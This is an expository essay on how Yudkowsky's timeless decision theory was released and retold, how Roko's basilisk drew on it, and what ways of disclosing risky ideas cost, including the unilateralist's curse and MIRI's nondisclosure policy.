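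Members got the manuscript in late September 2010, when one of them announced it in *Open Thread September, Part 3*. One reader praised its explanations but found nothing formal in it beyond what members already knew. Another gave up after about 25 of its 111 pages, skipped to the section on the timeless decision procedure, and found that Yudkowsky had postponed the formal version. The bibliography had one entry, and the text broke off before the end. Yudkowsky had promised cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in his abstract, but a reader complained that the paper never got that far. By 26 June 2011 there was a tidier copy with three pages of references and very little new text.

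Roko posted his argument on 23 July 2010, about two months before members were discussing the manuscript, so the manuscript's release can't have prompted his post. Most of his readers can only have known TDT from the outline, forum comments and posts about UDT, though Roko was an intern at the institute and may have seen more. Delaying the release for another year wouldn't have stopped him, because the ideas he used were already public.

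Papers for academics came later. MIRI recommended Altair's 2013 paper as an introduction for philosophers, computer scientists and mathematicians because it was shorter and more precise than Yudkowsky's, but still directed anyone who wanted to develop TDT to Yudkowsky's paper. Yudkowsky and Soares presented functional decision theory (FDT) in 2017, and Schwarz published his referee's report, *On Functional Decision Theory*, partly to explain why philosophers had been slow to take up their ideas.

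### What did Yudkowsky think was dangerous?

Neither Yudkowsky nor his institute seems to have published a judgement on whether TDT was safe to release. His reasons for delaying publication were the length of the work, his slow writing and his hope of a PhD. A LessWrong member recalled another, that he was using decision theory to test people who might join his research. None of these reasons concerns danger. Shortly before the manuscript appeared, he told a critic that TDT was unusual among his ideas because he could discuss it openly, which suggests that he thought it was safe.

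Yudkowsky had been more cautious about other work. He once wrote that a constructive theory of "reflective decision systems" would also be a theory of how to build a self-improving AI, and called it "a weapon of math destruction". One LessWrong member assumed that he had since changed his mind. Another thought he had meant a theory of agents that rewrite themselves, which TDT isn't. On either reading, he was worried that a theory might help somebody build a dangerous machine. TDT was little help for that, since it didn't have a finished algorithm. But a theory that is little help in building a dangerous machine can still give someone nightmares, or lead her to make terrible decisions about her own life.

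Yudkowsky came closer to this second kind of danger in his comments on the ingredients post. He discussed how an agent might gain by committing itself before others did, and compared this to throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of Chicken. He said that, given his understanding at the time, he would never try such things in real life. He was warning against using the reasoning, not against publishing it. The warnings were also in a long comment thread, where someone who had heard only the one-sentence version would never see them.

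### How readers reach beliefs the author didn't foresee

Nobody has tested how reading about TDT affects people's beliefs. The cases suggest four ways it can change them, but this is an interpretation of a few episodes, and other explanations are possible.

An author can check what follows from his theory by itself, but readers can combine it with premises it doesn't contain, as Roko did when he added a utilitarian AI that could work out who had failed to donate. Checking the theory against ten other beliefs popular on the same forum would mean considering 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and Roko's argument needed six premises. The author may also never think of a combination because he rejects one of the beliefs in it, while a reader who accepts them all may see the conclusion at once.

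People who retell a theory tend to drop its conditions, as when advice to refuse blackmailers who predict well enough became "never give in". If each person who repeats an idea has a 20% chance of leaving out a condition, the condition has about one chance in three of surviving five retellings (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Even accurate summaries leave things out. LessWrong's wiki states Yudkowsky's theory "in slogan form": decide as if you determined the output of the abstract computation you implement. A newcomer can't tell from this that TDT gives no unusual advice when nobody has copied or predicted her. Yudkowsky's own one-sentence version omits an instruction found in his three-sentence version, that the agent should take into account what she knows about the starting state of her computation. This instruction keeps her from treating her choice as if it could change her genes or her upbringing.

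A retelling can also attach a theory to the wrong argument. In *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk*, Bensinger writes that people who mention the basilisk on other sites don't seem very interested in Roko's specific claims. They usually discuss older ideas that Roko cited, such as TDT and CEV, or how Yudkowsky moderated the forum. TDT thus became notorious for an argument that Yudkowsky rejected.

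Readers also treat an author's reaction as evidence, as outsiders did when Yudkowsky banned discussion of Roko's basilisk. He couldn't have discovered this effect by rereading his theory, because his later ban caused it. Hints and delays can have a similar, smaller effect. People who hear for months about an important theory that its author won't explain may reasonably expect more than a rule for choosing boxes in Newcomb's problem.

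People can also turn a rule for idealised agents into a rule for their own lives, as Mojave says the Zizians did. This is often harmless. In March 2011 a LessWrong member published "How I Lost 100 Pounds Using TDT", and a dieter has some reason to treat today's decision about cake as settling tomorrow's, since she will probably reason the same way then. Another member compared ordinary honesty to one-boxing, because merchants open shops only where they expect most people not to steal, so communities of honest customers get better shops. A sceptic replied that people refrain from shoplifting because they fear getting caught. That explanation is simpler and needs only CDT, and many other everyday examples that people offer for TDT have similar explanations.

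Yudkowsky partly invited this use of his ideas. He was working on AIs that could edit their own programs, but *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* asks readers what they would do if their daughter were dying and box B might hold a serum with a 95% chance of curing her. It tells them, "Just do the act you envy." This is memorable advice for humans, but it leaves out every condition on which the theory depends.

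### Four ways to publish

An author who publishes everything at once gets the most criticism soonest. One reader of the ingredients post told Yudkowsky that valid criticisms of a complete explanation would lead to a stronger, repaired theory, and the game with three AIs shows how quickly such criticism can come. But publicity can be risky even when an idea is no secret, because most people may not know something that anyone could look up or work out. *We summarized the top info hazard articles*, a forum post, gives the example of people who poisoned capsules of the painkiller Tylenol. This had been possible for a long time, but cases started appearing all at once after publicity.

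The author can instead publish the theory with its conditions and with replies to likely misuses. Others can still criticize the theory, and it is harder for readers to add a premise without noticing. But this makes the text longer, and the author can answer only the misuses he has thought of. He also draws attention to each one he describes. This approach would be a mistake for an obscure danger, but it has made sense for TDT since the basilisk became better known than the theory.

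Private review before publication is common in computer security. Someone who finds a flaw in a program first tells the company that owns it, because the company can repair it. If the company doesn't reply, she publishes the flaw, or at least hints at it, so that users can protect themselves. Reviewers of an argument can't repair readers' beliefs in the same way, but they can spot a hidden premise or write a reply to be published with the argument. Roko was criticising a plan that his own institute hoped to carry out, so his colleagues, like the company, could have responded before he posted, either by answering him or by changing the plan. Such a review needs a deadline, because otherwise the reviewers can suppress an idea by never finishing.

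Withholding works better for technical secrets than for arguments. The US National Security Agency probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, a method of attacking ciphers, years before academics published it, and early nuclear physicists helped the Manhattan Project by keeping quiet about their results. Secrecy was useful in both cases because rivals lacked the knowledge. Withholding a frightening argument gives nobody a similar advantage, and people who share its premises can work it out on their own. Dai, for example, produced an alternative to TDT from only forum discussions and a few ideas of his own before Yudkowsky had written TDT up.

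A researcher who keeps quiet also gets no credit. *niplav's Shortform* describes a scheme for rewarding such people. The researcher writes down her dangerous idea and sends an organisation only a cryptographic hash of it, a short code computed from the text that doesn't reveal what it says. If the idea becomes public later, she submits her description. The organisation computes the hash of that description, and a match proves that she had the idea when she sent the code. niplav and a co-author think the disadvantages would probably outweigh the advantages in biosecurity, but that the opposite is true for research that makes AI more capable. The scheme would have been of little use to Roko, who wanted to warn people about a design and could do that only by telling them about it.

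### When one person can decide for everyone

Suppose five people independently think of the same harmful idea. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging that it is worth publishing. If any of them can publish it alone, the chance that it comes out is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

although each of them judges correctly nine times out of ten. With 20 people, the chance is 88%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The more people who can act alone, the more likely it is that somebody makes the mistake, and publication is hard to reverse. A person who waits can still publish next month, but a person who has published can't make everyone forget.

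The five could adopt a rule of publishing only when a majority is in favour. The harmful idea would then be published less than 1% of the time. If each of them also had a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a harmless idea, a majority would still approve it more than 99% of the time. Requiring all five to agree would be too strict, because at least one of them would block the harmless idea in 41% of cases.

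That last figure also applies to censorship. If any one of five moderators can delete a post, and each has a 10% chance of mistaking a harmless post for a dangerous one, a harmless post that all five examine has a 41% chance of being deleted. Anyone who worries about people publishing on their own authority should therefore also worry about people suppressing things that way.

Voting helps only if the voters make different mistakes. If all five voters have the same blind spot, they will be wrong together 10% of the time under any of these rules. Roko asked other LessWrong members for counterarguments, but many of them shared his premises. A better panel for a new decision theory would include a philosopher who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and perhaps someone who has never heard of the problem.

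### What secrecy costs

Secrecy deprives an author of critics, including ones he doesn't know exist. It also makes the decision to keep something secret hard to criticise, because people can't judge the reasons without learning what the secret is. *We summarized the top info hazard articles* adds that hazardous information makes it difficult for non-experts to enter a field. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued that people in secret projects tend to settle disputes politically, since they can't easily call on outside experts to support them. Others reply that some secretive government agencies have lasted for decades without obvious decay. This is a fair answer for an agency with thousands of staff who can criticise one another, but it is less reassuring for a small institute.

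Withholding an idea also encourages rumour, as two of Yudkowsky's decisions in 2010 suggest. He released a manuscript about TDT, and members complained that it was too long and had no equations. He also deleted Roko's post, and outsiders spent years guessing what he and his friends believed. The two texts differed too much for this to be a real experiment, since an essay about punishment by a future AI would have attracted more gossip than a paper on causal diagrams in any case. Still, people could read the manuscript, so they didn't have to guess what was in it.

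### Disclosure at MIRI

MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) describes "nondisclosure-by-default" as a policy for the institute's research overall. Under such a policy, results stay inside the organisation unless somebody decides to release them. MIRI had explained the change and its reasons for sharing less in its *2018 Update* (November 2018), which also appealed for software engineers to join.

This didn't end public work on decision theory and related subjects. Yudkowsky and Soares had published a revised version of their FDT paper in May 2018. In a fundraising post from about the time of the new policy, MIRI listed recent public results in agent foundations, the field that includes its decision theory, recommended a set of exercises to newcomers, and promised further papers. MIRI seems to have been most guarded about its newer lines of research, one of which sought "entirely new low-level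 foundations for optimization".

Some years earlier, when MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute, it had moved toward openness by starting to support research associates who could publish openly and releasing a list of open problems. Dai objected that public research on safe AI might help people build unsafe AI sooner, and that a large open community would be hard to close down later. Nesov agreed that the final stages should be secret but wanted to begin in the open, because he thought a closed project would probably never get going without some public theory to attract talented mathematicians.

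Nesov guessed that humanity had about a 5% chance of ever building a safe AI if people worked on the problem before anyone could emulate human brains on computers, and a 3% chance if they didn't. Dai thought that waiting might offer better prospects. Both men were weighing the danger of helping someone build an AI. Their compromise of open research first and secrecy later makes sense for that danger, because a theory becomes more useful to a builder as it nears completion. It makes less sense when the danger is that people will misunderstand the ideas, since a half-finished theory is easier to misunderstand.

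### What a careful popular account would include

A writer explaining TDT to the public can start with two calculators or a copied mind instead of a superintelligence, because readers can see why the two results have to match. She should put the rule and its main condition in the same sentence, so that a person who repeats one is likely to repeat the other. For example, she could write that if somebody has copied your way of deciding, or has worked out what it will lead you to do, you should choose as if you were also choosing for the copy and determining the forecast. She can then add that TDT otherwise gives the same advice as ordinary causal reasoning, and use the chewing gum example to show that correlation alone isn't enough.

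A theorist who discusses threats should say how accurate a selective blackmailer's forecasts must be before refusing him is the better policy. The threshold is about 91% when the punishment would do ten times as much harm as meeting the demand. She should also include someone whom refusal can't deter, such as a policeman with a warrant.

She should also say that philosophers still dispute the theory and that the problem of logical counterfactuals remains open. TDT isn't the latest theory of its kind. Yudkowsky, who invented it, wrote in a note he added to *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* in 2015 that Dai's UDT "dominates both causal and timeless decision theory". By his account, an article that presents TDT as what LessWrong's decision theorists now believe is out of date.

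Describing the theory in terms of commitments can make it less strange, because most readers already understand the benefit of being someone who keeps promises. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* takes this approach and presents it as a way out of the deadlock between LessWrong members and academic philosophers, who may be trying to do different things. But commitment should be offered as a comparison, not a definition, because Yudkowsky called the need for precommitments "an expensive retreat to second-best" and wanted an agent that would do well without them.

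If the writer includes the basilisk at all, she should give the main objections in the same paragraph as the argument, because most retellings would leave out objections saved for the end of the article. She should also avoid vivid descriptions of the torture and warnings that it is dangerous to read on.

Readers will want to know whether they should use the theory to make their own decisions. The report should tell them that Yudkowsky developed it with self-modifying AIs in mind, that people can rarely tell how closely somebody else's reasoning matches their own, and that he warned against trying its riskier applications. That warning belongs in the main text. If the writer leaves out the mathematics, she should explain that she did so to save space and tell readers where to find it, so that nobody thinks it is being kept secret. Altair's paper has the short formal version, and Yudkowsky's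 manuscript has the full argument, including the example of the four friends and two sodas.
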